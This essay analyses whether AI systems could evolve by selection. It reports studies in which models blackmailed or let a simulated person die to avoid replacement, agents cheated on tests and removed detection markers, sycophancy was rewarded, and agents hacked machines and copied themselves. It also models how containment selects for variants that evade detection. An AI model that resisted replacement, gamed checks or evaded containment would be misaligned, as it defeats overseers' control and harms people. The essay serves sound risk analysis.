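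The best-known tests come from a June 2025 Anthropic study. The researchers gave language models tasks at simulated companies and tools such as email, then let them discover that someone planned to replace them or that the company's goals conflicted with their own. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) reports that essentially every model was willing to attempt blackmail or corporate espionage, and that some let a person die in the simulation. *Precautionary reasoning and AI survival strategies* notes that the pattern appeared across 16 models from all the developers tested.

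Some features of this behaviour fit Boudry's explanation. The scenarios were dramatic and left few alternatives, like the plot of a thriller. In related tests where models interfered with attempts to shut them down, a small change in wording could make the same model comply. An essay in the Human Progress newsletter takes this as evidence of role-play rather than a lasting drive to survive.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. We would expect the opposite if models were only playing a part. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the researchers didn't control what the model concluded, and a model can follow the logic of a story without mentioning it. Still, it suggests that tests a model can recognise may underestimate bad behaviour.

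Models also misbehave when the task gives them no dramatic story to continue. In Vaid's 2026 experiments, agents given an ordinary programming problem and a faulty test sometimes cheated despite clear instructions not to. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent removed the markers researchers used to detect invented tool calls. These agents may have been imitating programmers who take shortcuts, but if that counts as "continuing a story", the phrase means little more than "doing something learned from training data". Müller and colleagues also cite a March 2026 magazine report of an AI agent blackmailing a software developer, this time outside a laboratory.

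Boudry is therefore right that such behaviour need not come from a survival instinct, but wrong to treat it as mostly a product of the scenario. The origin of the behaviour matters little to a victim, since a threatening email does the same damage whether or not the agent is role-playing. It matters more for the evolutionary argument. None of these studies shows that deceptive models left more successors than honest ones, and developers usually respond to such findings by retraining the model.

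If a company trains its next model on users' ratings of the current one, a misleading answer that earns a good rating affects what the next model inherits. Boudry's further claim, that a deployed model's future propagation does not depend at all on how well it deceives anyone, is therefore too strong.

### The premises in practice

Whether Hendrycks's premises hold depends on the kind of system and on who can correct it. The table compares three kinds of AI product with an ecosystem where nobody controls copying.

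| Case | Lewontin's conditions | Strong selection | Selfish traits favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot selected for engagement | Yes, if new versions descend from successful ones | Yes | Yes, where longer use harms people |
| Popular open-weight fine-tune | Yes | Varies between communities | Sometimes, mainly at the expense of outsiders |
| Sycophantic assistant | Partly | Yes, if ratings decide | Yes, until the company intervenes |
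| Uncontrolled ecosystem | Yes | Depends on competition for machines | Likely, unless copies need people's goodwill |

#### A companion chatbot

Suppose a company tests several versions of an AI companion each month and develops the next ones from whichever keeps users talking longest. Whenever a user says goodbye, one version says it will be lonely, and its users stay 10% longer. If the extra time is bad for users, all three premises hold. In discussing Xiaoice, a Chinese companion service, Hendrycks similarly predicted that people who rely on an AI system emotionally will resist switching it off, even if it becomes dangerous in other ways.

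Boudry's comparison with cigarettes also fits, since the company chose to maximise time spent and could choose something else. But users' attachment to a model can make it harder for a company to change course. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users protested that they missed the old model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. GPT-4o was a general assistant and did nothing to organise the protests, but its appeal kept it in service after OpenAI had decided to retire it.

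#### A popular open-weight fine-tune

A hobbyist might fine-tune an open-weight model to refuse fewer requests. Thousands of people could then download it, and some could merge it into their own models. This is the clearest case of Lewontin's conditions, because the descendants inherit the weights themselves and anyone can add variation.

The result of selection depends on what users want. Most will want a model that obeys them, which supports Boudry and Friederich's argument, but obedience to one person can harm another. A model that helps with fraud is well domesticated from the fraudster's point of view, but it may still count as selfish under the stricter definition because it spreads at the victims' expense.

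The main difference from a company's chatbot is that the hobbyist's model is harder to correct. The hobbyist can publish a safer version but cannot recall the old one, and people who prefer the old one will keep copying it. In terms of the Price equation, nobody can retrain the whole population. Hendrycks's second premise is therefore stronger here than for a model that one company runs, even though no single user faces much competitive pressure.

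#### A sycophantic assistant

A sycophantic assistant tells people what they want to hear. Suppose users are wrong about 10% of the questions they ask, and approve of 90% of answers that agree with them but only 50% of those that correct them. An honest assistant would earn approval for 86% of its answers and a sycophantic one for 90%. If each variant left successors in proportion to its approval rate, a sycophantic variant that started at 1% of the population would need about 101 generations to reach half. A company that always keeps the highest-rated version would choose it in the first generation. Human control can therefore make selection for a harmful trait much faster.

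Something close to this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users excessively. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the small group of users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it. Much of the change came from training a single model, which does not meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution. Selection occurred when OpenAI compared the new version with the old and chose to release it.

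This case partly supports both sides. Hendrycks warned in 2023 that rewarding models for answers people approve of would encourage them to say what people expect to hear. Boudry and Friederich can point out that the company noticed and reversed the change, as a breeder would. The company acted quickly because the flattery was absurd enough for users to complain, but a slight bias that pleased everyone could have gone uncorrected.

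#### An ecosystem without a breeder

If nobody controlled copying, selection would favour helpfulness only when it led to more successors, and the third premise would be at its strongest. Even so, an agent that paid for its servers through honest work might outlast one that stole, if theft led people to shut the thief down. Selfishness would have the clearest advantage where agents could get computing power without anyone's consent and harm people without being noticed.

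## How evolution without a breeder could start and proceed

Evolution outside human control would need a population of AI systems that multiplies faster than people remove it. Nobody has documented such a population. One could form if somebody released a replicator on purpose, if a replicator escaped by accident, or if people gradually lost track of agents they had allowed to copy themselves. The first replicators would probably be bad at copying themselves, so whether evolution continued would depend largely on whether they could improve before they died out.

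### How uncontrolled copying could start

A deliberate release needs a capable model and a person who wants to release it. GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that directed the copying in Anthropic's eight-machine network, is free to download. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards against misuse in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, but a US government institute also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. As for motive, people have written and released computer worms for decades, and *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions a developer who openly wants to create self-replicating agents and release them.

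The evidence for an accidental start is indirect. After what Sky News' *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026) calls the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, less internet access and tighter control of model weights. The company evidently thought its earlier containment was too weak, but its response is not evidence that any system copied itself. Boudry doubts that AI is close to evolving in the wild, but still finds it plausible that an accidental or malicious release will happen at some point.

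People could begin to lose oversight of AI agents through an ordinary request. In an example from *Personality Self-Replicators*, a woman tells her OpenClaw agent to put a copy of itself on a rented server, and by morning she has two agents with the same personality. If she forgets about the second agent and it later makes a third, nobody is supervising these copies. Something similar could happen inside AI companies. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, studied how four AI companies use unreleased models. According to podcast host Robert Wiblin, METR concluded that models could now run small "rogue deployments", operations that pursue goals their developers may not share. A small hidden deployment would still have to grow and spread much further to become a growing population.

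### From a poor replicator to a good one

New diseases face the same difficulty. A virus that jumps from an animal to a human often spreads badly between people, so the outbreak fades, but every new infection gives the virus another chance to mutate. Antia, Regoes and colleagues (2003), in *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases*, modelled how a virus that would otherwise disappear can start an epidemic this way. Applied to AI replicators, their model works as follows:

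- Each release starts with one instance. The number of copies an instance makes is random (it follows a Poisson distribution) and averages R, which is below 1.
- Each new copy has a small chance, µ, of being a variant whose R is above 1.
- The variant's line either dies out early through bad luck or establishes itself and keeps growing.

Suppose R is 0.8. A release leads to an average of 0.8 copies in the next generation, 0.64 in the one after that, and so on. The total is

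R + R² + R³ + … = R/(1 − R) = 4.

Now suppose the variant has an R of 1.5. Its line dies out only if the lines of all its copies die out, so its chance *s* of establishing itself satisfies

*s* = 1 − exp(−1.5*s*),

which gives *s* = 0.58. If one copy in 1,000 is such a variant, a release succeeds with a probability of about 4 × 0.001 × 0.58 = 0.0023. That looks negligible, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 releases succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0023)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

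A thousand releases is conceivable. One careless owner could be enough to cause a release in this sense, and people had already made 51,000 separate copies of OpenClaw's code to modify when *Personality Self-Replicators* was published.

The result depends on several assumptions. A single change turns a failing replicator into a successful one, all copies of a given type have the same R, suitable machines never run out, and defenders learn nothing from one release to the next. Changing one number or assumption at a time gives these results:

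| Case | Chance per release | Chance over 1,000 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.23% | 90% |
| R is 0.4 instead of 0.8 | 0.04% | 32% |
| R is 0.9 instead of 0.8 | 0.52% | 99% |
| Two changes needed, and the first brings no benefit | 0.0009% | 0.9% |
| One copy in 20 is a successful variant | 8% | Practically 100% |

The chance depends most on how many changes are needed. If two were needed, reaching a 90% chance would take about 250,000 releases rather than 1,000. Nobody knows how many changes separate today's agents from a self-sustaining replicator, so the 90% illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast. If defenders learned enough to halve R after the first 100 releases, the chance over all 1,000 would fall from 90% to 44%.

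Antia and colleagues, who focused mainly on R, showed that any increase in R makes an epidemic more likely, even if R stays below 1, because longer chains of infection give the pathogen more chances to mutate. In the table, doubling R from 0.4 to 0.8 makes each release six times as likely to succeed.

AI replicators could benefit from such a rise without evolving. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the success rate of leading models in Palisade's break-in tests rose from 6% to 81% in a year. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* attributes this to better coding and autonomous work, which developers want for other reasons. Pathogens can likewise become better at infecting humans through changes that happen by coincidence in their animal hosts.

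This partly answers Boudry's objection to the "Wuhan moment" that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn of. Boudry points out that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had been evolving to spread for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have bred AI systems for other purposes. That is a good reason to expect a low R at first, but R may not stay low, since the skills that make an agent useful also help it copy itself.

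### When containment selects for escape

People would try to remove a spreading replicator, and their efforts would become part of its environment. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue, in a passage quoted by Boudry, that imperfect containment of something that evolves is "bound to undermine its own efficiency", because containment favours the variants that get around it.

Antibiotic resistance is the best-documented case of evolution without a breeder. A drug kills the susceptible bacteria, and the descendants of the resistant ones take over the space. The drug only has to remove the competitors of bacteria that already have the resistance mutation, not cause the mutation itself. Gu, Zhou and Wang (2021), in *Evolutionary Mechanisms of Infectious Diseases*, describe drug resistance and the evasion of the body's defences as results of a constant arms race between microbes and their hosts.

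A calculation shows why this can go unnoticed. Suppose 100,000 copies of an AI replicator are running, and 100 of them are variants that a new security measure rarely detects. Ordinary copies have an R of 1.5. The variants have an R of 1.3 because hiding slows their replication, so without the measure their share of the population would shrink. The measure then stops 60% of new ordinary copies and 10% of new variants, which reduces R to 0.6 for ordinary copies and 1.17 for variants.

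The measure seems to work for 12 generations, as the population falls from 100,000 to about 900. But by then three-quarters of the remaining copies are variants. The population then grows, and after 44 generations it is back at 100,000, with almost no ordinary copies left. Defenders who counted only the total would have reported a 99% reduction shortly before the measure failed.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that this will happen unless containment is 100% efficient. That condition is too strict, because containment succeeds if it keeps every variant's R below 1. In the example, the variants would die out too if the measure stopped just over 23% of their copies instead of 10%.

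Combining measures also helps. If one copy in 1,000 can evade one measure, one in 1,000 can evade another, and the two abilities are unrelated, one in a million can evade both. A population of 100,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing such a copy. Doctors combine drugs against tuberculosis and HIV for the same reason. Acting early also helps, because a small population has had fewer chances to produce a variant that can escape.

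People have contained evolving pathogens before. *Evolutionary perspectives on human infectious diseases* (Echaubard, Rudge and Lefevre, 2018) credits modern medicine with eradicating smallpox and controlling polio, measles and rubella. But smallpox may have been easier to contain than an AI replicator would be. It infected only humans, its symptoms were easy to see, and survivors rarely caught it again. A replicator on a TV box may show no symptoms, and somebody can reinfect the box after its owner cleans it. Open-weight models also resemble an animal reservoir, because even if people deleted every running copy of a replicator, the weights would still be available to start another.

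Anthropic does not assume that people could eliminate replicators on small devices. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company's advice to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

### Why computer viruses have hardly evolved

Computer viruses and worms seem to contradict all this. They have copied themselves across other people's machines since the 1980s while defenders have tried to remove them, yet natural selection has had very little effect on them. Attackers created more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007. People had designed every one, as far as Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami could tell in *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2011).

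One of their explanations is that ordinary software breaks too easily. In the languages researchers use for digital organisms, several per cent to tens of per cent of mutations leave the program working. They write that only a fraction of a per cent of ordinary PC machine code tolerates mutation. *Software Mutational Robustness* found much greater tolerance, perhaps because that study altered whole instructions and statements instead of raw bits. Fragile code is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

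Iliopoulos and colleagues also point out that the variation malware does have is mostly superficial. Some viruses rewrite their code whenever they copy themselves, so each copy looks different to a scanner but behaves the same way, which they call "cryptic variation". A defence that recognises the behaviour works against every copy, and no copy has a new ability that selection could favour.

Their conclusion that differences in fitness can never arise among such viruses is too strong, as their own examples show. In one case, an accident damaged a nonessential part of a virus from the CIH family. The virus could still copy itself, and most scanners no longer recognised it. In another, a fault in Microsoft Word corrupted viruses written in its macro language and produced thousands of variants, many of which could survive because Word skipped the damaged lines. In both cases, copies inherited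 the accidental changes, and the CIH variant also had an advantage over its parent. But the changes only made the viruses harder to recognise, and an updated scanner could remove that advantage.

Human programmers provided much better variation than accidents did. When defenders learned to stop one type of malware, attackers could write another without waiting for a lucky error. *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) compares 25 years of malware history with succession, in which one community of species replaces another, as when shrubs and then trees grow over an abandoned field. New types of malware became common as computers changed, as malware competed and as antivirus software improved. This looks like evolution if the programmers count as part of the system, since they copied and modified what worked, but the programs did not evolve this way on their own.

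People also kept malware going when it would otherwise have died out. In 2021 police forces from eight countries seized the servers behind the malware Emotet. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that Emotet was spreading again within a year because criminals had rebuilt the network.

#### Do language models remove the obstacle?

Language models can do much of what the programmers did, since they can write working changes that give a program new abilities instead of a new appearance. Jack Clark's *Import AI 467* describes a prototype from researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions. It uses an open-weight model to break into computers, then runs the model on those machines' graphics processors to work out how to reach more. In Palisade's tests, the agents did not know the targets' weaknesses in advance and succeeded against three different kinds.

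Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a Swiss business school, told Live Science that this is "more a worm with a planner attached" than a mind spreading itself. The description is fair, but earlier worms had no planner.

However, a population of agents can solve new problems without evolving. If an agent's copies receive only its original files, they may all be highly adaptable and still be identical. The population could evolve if agents passed on what they had learned, as agents did through notes in Anthropic's installation experiments.

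A clever model may even weaken selection, because inheriting a solution is only a small advantage if every copy can find its own way around an obstacle in a few minutes. The advantage is larger if the model is slow or expensive to run, because a copy that already has the answer saves hours of computing. These conditions would be more common on cheap devices than in data centres.

Language models have thus removed the main obstacle to useful variation, but this does not show that the rest of the process works. A lineage would still need to keep its improvements and last long enough for them to spread. Malware also suggests that people would remain involved, because anyone who profited from an AI worm could improve it by hand. The result would be a mixture of breeding and natural selection.

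### Replicators made of text

Text avoids some of these difficulties, because it is small and a language model can easily rewrite it. *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that the files that make an OpenClaw agent distinctive take up about 50 kilobytes. Even a megabyte of text takes about a second to upload over a slow home connection, while a terabyte of model weights would take more than nine days. Text can replicate through AI assistants, human users or an agent that copies its own files.

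In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated self-copying prompts, which made AI email assistants include the same prompt in their own messages so that the assistants receiving them could pass it on. The ideologies that Papadopoulos and colleagues spread between agents worked in a similar way. Self-copying prompts can meet all of Lewontin's conditions, but no experiment has yet shown one improving as it spreads on its own.

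The case for chatbot personas is less clear. In 2025 Adele Lopez described "parasitic" personas that appeared in conversations with chatbots and seemed to spread with their users' help. Some users posted texts online that were meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chats. This kind of spread depends on people, as it does with a chain letter, which can spread whether or not its contents are true.

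Variation is easy to find among such personas, but heredity is harder to establish. If two people using the same chatbot meet similar personas, one may have passed text to the other, or the model may tend to produce that persona in long, emotional conversations. In the second case, neither persona descended from the other. To tell the difference, researchers could start new chats with a persona's text, an unrelated persona's text or neither, and measure which results resemble the supposed parent. They would also have to count how many successors different versions left. The cases Lopez collected cannot provide that count because people had chosen to make them public, and nobody knows how many similar texts failed to spread.

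Agents that copy their own personality files would need less help. *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that they can plan, unlike viruses, and are easier to copy than large models. Their files can change a great deal and still work, and two agents can merge parts of their files even if they aren't meaningfully the same species. If such agents spread, selection would favour those that were better at copying themselves or more inclined to do so. The underlying model would still limit what they could achieve.

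| Text replicator | Heredity | Who makes the copies | Evidence of natural selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying prompt | Strong if agents copy it word for word | AI assistants and agents | None beyond experiments in which researchers chose the versions |
| "Parasitic" persona | Uncertain | Users, with a chatbot's help | None measured |
| Agent that copies its personality files | Strong | The agent | None, because nobody has documented a self-sustaining population |

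### How fast could uncontrolled evolution be?

The speed of growth depends on both R and the length of a generation. If a generation lasts a time *T*, the population doubles in

*T* × ln 2 / ln R.

In one Palisade test, an agent running a 27-billion-parameter model jumped from the United States to Canada, Finland and India and left a working copy in each country. Each jump took about 50 minutes on average, according to The Decoder. At that pace, a population with an R of 2 would double every 50 minutes, and one instance would become a million in about 17 hours. With an R of 1.05, it would double only every 12 hours. The test does not show what R would be outside the laboratory, where few machines would be both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. Zhou and Freeman expect replicators on small devices to grow more slowly, with a doubling time of days.

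Evolution takes longer than growth, because a new variant has to displace the old ones. Suppose a variant starts as one copy in 10,000 and leaves 10% more successors per generation than its rivals. It needs about 97 generations to reach half the population. Building a complex new ability can take far longer. Iliopoulos and colleagues mention a strain of *E. coli* that evolved the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations, and argue that computer viruses could go through as many generations within weeks. That would require a generation time of about a minute. AI replicators would probably be slower:

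| Generation time | 97 generations | 31,500 generations |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 1.6 hours | 22 days |
| 50 minutes | 3.4 days | 3 years |
| Four days | 13 months | 345 years |

The last column assumes that AI systems would need as many generations as bacteria do, which underestimates their speed if a language model writes the changes. Lo and Zhao's simulations showed how many generations such directed changes can save. But an AI system must run a model to produce these changes, whereas bacteria mutate without this extra step.

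Changes are slow to write and test on cheap hardware. Suppose an agent needs 100,000 tokens to write and test one change to itself. This takes three days at the speed of Anthropic's 15 TV boxes. It takes about 50 seconds on an H100 data-centre chip, based on the output implied by 量子位's figures. An agent that pays a company to run its model avoids the delay, but has to earn or steal the money for every attempt.

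A large population could compensate for slow individuals. The Kimwolf network controlled two million devices at its peak. If a replicator controlled as many, and each group of 15 worked at the speed measured on the TV boxes, the groups could together test about 45,000 changes a day. If one change in 1,000 were an improvement, they would find about 45 improvements a day. But these would arise in different lineages and would have to spread by outcompeting other variants or by passing directly between systems.

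By the same arithmetic, defenders have the advantage at the beginning. Ten groups, or 150 devices, could test only three or four changes a day and would need about 300 days to find one improvement. A replicator with an R below 1 would rarely last that long, so a line on cheap devices would probably have to start with an R above 1 or get its early improvements from people.

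## Could evolving AI be dangerous before general intelligence?

A system can have a great deal of general intelligence and no capacity to evolve, or the reverse.

| System | General intelligence | Capacity to evolve |
|---|---|---|
| Rabies virus | None | High, because it multiplies in its hosts and its offspring inherit mutations |
| Chess program | None, although it beats every human at chess | None, because people make all the copies and changes |
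| Frontier model run by a company | High but uneven | Low while the company controls the copies |
| Small model that can copy itself | Low | Unknown, because nobody has documented a lasting population |

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry more about AI's ability to evolve than about general intelligence, the focus of most discussion of catastrophic AI risk. In a passage Boudry quotes, they write that evolvable AI "might pose risks long before it would evolve to that point", meaning before it exceeds human cognitive capacity.

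*Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper on the ethics of breeding robots, had already made a similar claim about robots. It argued that robots with the intelligence of animals could do significant harm because of their physical strength, and that many weak robots could cooperate as ants and wasps do. Software has no body, so the argument that evolving software could be dangerous needs a different basis.

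### The argument

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's case has three premises:

1. A replicator can harm or manipulate a host without being more intelligent than the host.
2. Replicators that spread will compete with people for shared resources, or damage those resources as a side effect.
3. AI replicators can begin to evolve before AI reaches general intelligence.

If all three are true, evolving AI could be dangerous before AGI, but that doesn't establish how dangerous it would be. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that some self-replicating systems might spread widely and still be far from capable of large-scale harm.

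Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also cite in support their opponents Boudry and Friederich, who they say concede that the risks are grave if AI systems "go feral". But the abstract of Boudry and Friederich's paper, reprinted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), makes this concession only for superintelligent AI, so it does not apply to the period before AGI. Boudry's later essay concedes more, saying without mention of superintelligence that everyone in the debate agrees blind evolution is dangerous.

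### Does the rabies analogy carry over?

The rabies virus changes the behaviour of infected mammals in ways that help it spread. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use this example, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. An infected dog may become aggressive and bite, passing on the virus in its saliva. The virus has five genes and no nervous system, so the first premise is true of living things.

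However, rabies evolved this ability in mammals over a very long time. Variants that usefully altered their hosts' behaviour left more copies, so the effect became more reliable. The first AI replicators would have no such history.

AI systems might not need to evolve the ability to manipulate people. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of persuasion, flattery and threats. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry note that current models can already exploit people's desire for affection and attention. Training has therefore provided an ability that a virus could get only through evolution, but it hasn't connected manipulation to copying. Rabies spreads by making dogs bite, while a chatbot that charms its users gains extra successors only if they keep it in service or install it elsewhere.

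Rabies also shows how limited such a danger can be. It kills nearly everyone who develops symptoms, but it doesn't threaten humanity because people hardly ever infect each other, which keeps its reproduction number among humans far below 1. An AI replicator could likewise do terrible harm to some of the people it reached and still fail to spread through a society.

### How much could replicators take?

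People and AI replicators need only some of the same things, most obviously computers and electricity. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, cites the ecological principle that two species cannot stably share one niche, but leaves open whether AI shares ours.

Replicators on cheap devices would take very little of either. Suppose a population of them controlled two million TV boxes, as many devices as the Kimwolf network had at its peak, and each box used 5 watts. Together the boxes would use about 88 gigawatt-hours a year, or about 0.0003% of the roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours the world generates. Taking 1% of the world's electricity would require nearly seven billion boxes. A population that doubled every four days could grow from two million to seven billion in 47 days, but it would run out of vulnerable devices long before then.

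The boxes' computing power would be even less impressive. The Chinese outlet 量子位 estimates that they would match about 40 data-centre chips. Hintze says renting one Nvidia H200 chip for two days costs $100 to $200. At that price, anyone could rent 40 for $2,000 to $4,000 a day.

Replicators in data centres could divert much more. Taking over ten thousand H200s would be a serious theft, costing $500,000 to $1 million a day. But Hintze expects the covert spread of a current large model to be easy to detect, because training, storing and running one takes so many computing resources.

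The second premise is therefore weak if it means replicators would soon leave people short of electricity or computers. Side effects are a better reason for concern. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give the example of cyanobacteria, which released oxygen as a by-product of photosynthesis and made much of the planet hostile to the organisms that lived there before. This happened without malice or even competition for the same food.

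The cyanobacteria could do this because there were so many of them and every other organism shared the same air and water. A digital equivalent would have to disrupt something that nearly everyone relies on, such as communication networks. That could take far fewer machines than monopolising the electricity supply would. Removing the replicators could also do more damage than the replicators themselves, for example if a hospital had to disconnect its computers to clean them.

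### Can language models evolve below general intelligence?

Bacteria evolve without any intelligence, so the third premise is plausible from the start. Hintze tested it on language models small enough to train from nothing in every generation. Each model's inheritance was a short text, its "genome", which worked both as a program and as training data, much like the description in von Neumann's machine. A generation had four steps:

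1. A sandbox ran the text as a program.
2. The program built a new model and trained it to reproduce the text.
3. The sandbox gave the new model the prompt "Let there be life!", and the model wrote out the text, sometimes with errors.
4. The result became the genome of the next generation.

The first genome was 1,791 bytes long and produced models with about 1.2 million parameters. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring were exact copies. The rest had errors that broke the program. Hintze then added comments, which computers skip when they run a program, and a mutation in one of them survived. All 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it. In another version of the genome, only the part that controlled the model's behaviour in a simple block-catching task varied. That lineage evolved a perfect solution in 107 steps.

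The third premise is literally true, because language models with no general ability can evolve. These models could not do anything dangerous, but Hintze warns that somebody could select similar ones for their ability to exploit a security weakness.

More capable models are harder to reproduce this way, because a short text cannot contain everything they have learned. Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to generate training text for a new model. After two days on an H200, the new model had recovered only about a third of Qwen3-0.6B's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Training it on five times as much text would take 10 to 16 days. Training a population of 100 such models would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

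Copying the weights directly takes much less compute, but exact copies don't vary. When Hintze let small networks mutate their own weights as they copied them, the mutations often damaged the networks' ability to copy themselves, and most populations with the highest mutation rate died out. The 12 that survived had all disabled their own mutation, so they stopped evolving. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which identical offspring didn't count, and all 80 died out.

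Hintze concludes that large, capable models are not on a path to Darwinian evolution. That may be right for the weights alone, but an agent's weights can stay the same while its instructions, memories or adapters vary, and the experiments did not include such agents. They also did not include copying a model and then fine-tuning the copy on inherited data. Hintze would call this "Lamarckian self-modification" and exclude it from Darwinian evolution. Under Lewontin's conditions, it would still be evolution if the inherited changes affected how many further copies were made.

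### The objection about order

A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that dangerous replicators would come before AGI. To last on the open internet, a population has to keep finding machines to run on, recover from failures and cope as people change their defences. If that required nearly general abilities, evolution in the wild would begin at about the same time as AGI.

An AI does not gain the ability to replicate just by becoming more intelligent. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* describes a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The reply was that this could not happen unless computers learned to replicate without any human help and kept getting better at it. The objection about order raises the reverse question of whether replication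 requires great intelligence.

The evidence so far suggests that much of self-replication does not require general intelligence. Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can already do many of the steps. In Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* and in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), models that fit on a single graphics processor completed the whole process on test networks.

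Hintze also looked for the least capable model that could write a self-replicating genome of the kind used in the experiments. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two open-weight models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. None of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally, all with 30 billion parameters or fewer, succeeded. Writing such a genome is a different task from copying files to other people's computers, but both lines of evidence put the minimum capability needed well below AGI.

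None of these tests required a population to survive for months while people tried to remove it. Surviving that long is the part of replication most likely to need general ability, so the objection still applies to lasting populations. The objection is weaker if the replicators can get help. The people who run ordinary malware repair it by hand, and an agent that uses a company's model has access to far more ability than its own files contain. Rabies similarly depends on its host's cells to make its proteins.

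#### What "before AGI" means at the end of 2026

"Before AGI" can mean a time before anyone has built AGI or a level of ability below AGI. This distinction has become important by the end of 2026 because the best models outperform most specialists in programming and mathematics but still make mistakes on tasks that people find easy. A model can therefore have superhuman skill at everything replication requires and still fall short of AGI.

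If "before general intelligence" refers to time, evolution may have little time left to act. In the earlier example, a variant with a 10% advantage needed about 13 months to reach half the population if each generation lasted four days. Three years would allow fewer than three such replacements in a row. Faster machines and changes designed by language models would speed this up. Even so, a replicator that caused serious damage before anyone built AGI would probably do so mainly with abilities people had given it.

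If "before general intelligence" refers to a system's ability, the danger would not end when AGI arrived, although defenders would have better tools. A small model on a TV box would still be far below general intelligence even if a company had an AGI running in its data centre. The first premise and the evidence on small models support this reading much better.

### Would the arms race end in catastrophe?

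Boudry thinks uncontrolled AI replicators will probably appear at some point and be very hard to eliminate, but does not expect them to destroy humanity. In most evolutionary arms races, both sides keep adapting and neither wins for good. A new computer virus has an advantage until defenders recognise it, which happens long before it infects every computer. Parasites and predators rarely drive their hosts or prey to extinction.

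Humans are an exception, because they helped exterminate many large mammals in the late Pleistocene. Boudry replies that this was a contest between a technologically skilled species and large, dumb animals, whereas uncontrolled AI systems would have to compete with well-behaved ones that people would use to hunt them down. In Boudry's view, humanity's existence would be at risk only if a rogue system improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond.

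#### Parasites and hosts

A parasite that kills its hosts too quickly may run out of them. An AI replicator's hosts are computers, and it needs people only to keep those computers running. For now this dependence is strong, and a replicator that brought down the power grid would also shut down the computers it runs on. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry list self-maintenance as something AI systems still get from humans.

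But a variant can spread even if its success later destroys the whole population, because selection depends only on how well variants reproduce now. One of Hintze's populations died out after a sterile replicator that required almost nothing to produce took over. A parasite can also wipe out one host species while surviving on another. The chytrid fungus has contributed to the extinction of dozens of amphibian species, and it can persist in species that tolerate it.

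Boudry's examples are evidence against the claim that evolving AI would wipe out humanity, but much weaker evidence that it would be safe, because a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the 20th century without coming close to ending humanity. An arms race that nobody wins can also be catastrophic for the people who live through it.

Boudry adds that viruses often evolve to become less lethal. Something similar could happen to AI replicators, because people will unplug a TV box that stops working and leave a working one plugged in. This would favour replicators that do little harm to a device's owner, but it would not protect anyone else, because an owner has no reason to remove a box that plays films normally while it sends fraudulent messages to strangers.

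#### AI systems as defenders

Defenders would have far more computing power than replicators on household devices. They could match the output of two million TV boxes by renting 40 data-centre chips for a few thousand dollars a day, and they could run much better models. It is therefore reasonable to expect, as Boudry does, that AI will help defenders.

Once defenders find a weakness, somebody still has to repair the device. Anthropic concentrated on household devices because they are typically poorly secured, Reuters reports, and even a highly intelligent AI in a data centre cannot update a device whose manufacturer no longer supports it. Defenders could block the device's traffic instead, which might contain the replicator without removing it. The history of computer viruses is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about a replicator that evolves, because those viruses hardly did.

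### Precaution under uncertainty

Müller and colleagues answer doubts about how close the danger is by appealing to the precautionary principle. They quote the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which a lack of full scientific certainty about serious or irreversible damage is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". They go further than the declaration by arguing that, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, the only acceptable course is to address the risks "according to the worst possible outcomes" within the range of expert opinion.

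The Rio Declaration allows governments to compare the cost of a measure with its benefit. A rule based on the worst outcome, by contrast, ignores probability, so it would require the same response to a one-in-ten danger as to a one-in-a-billion danger.

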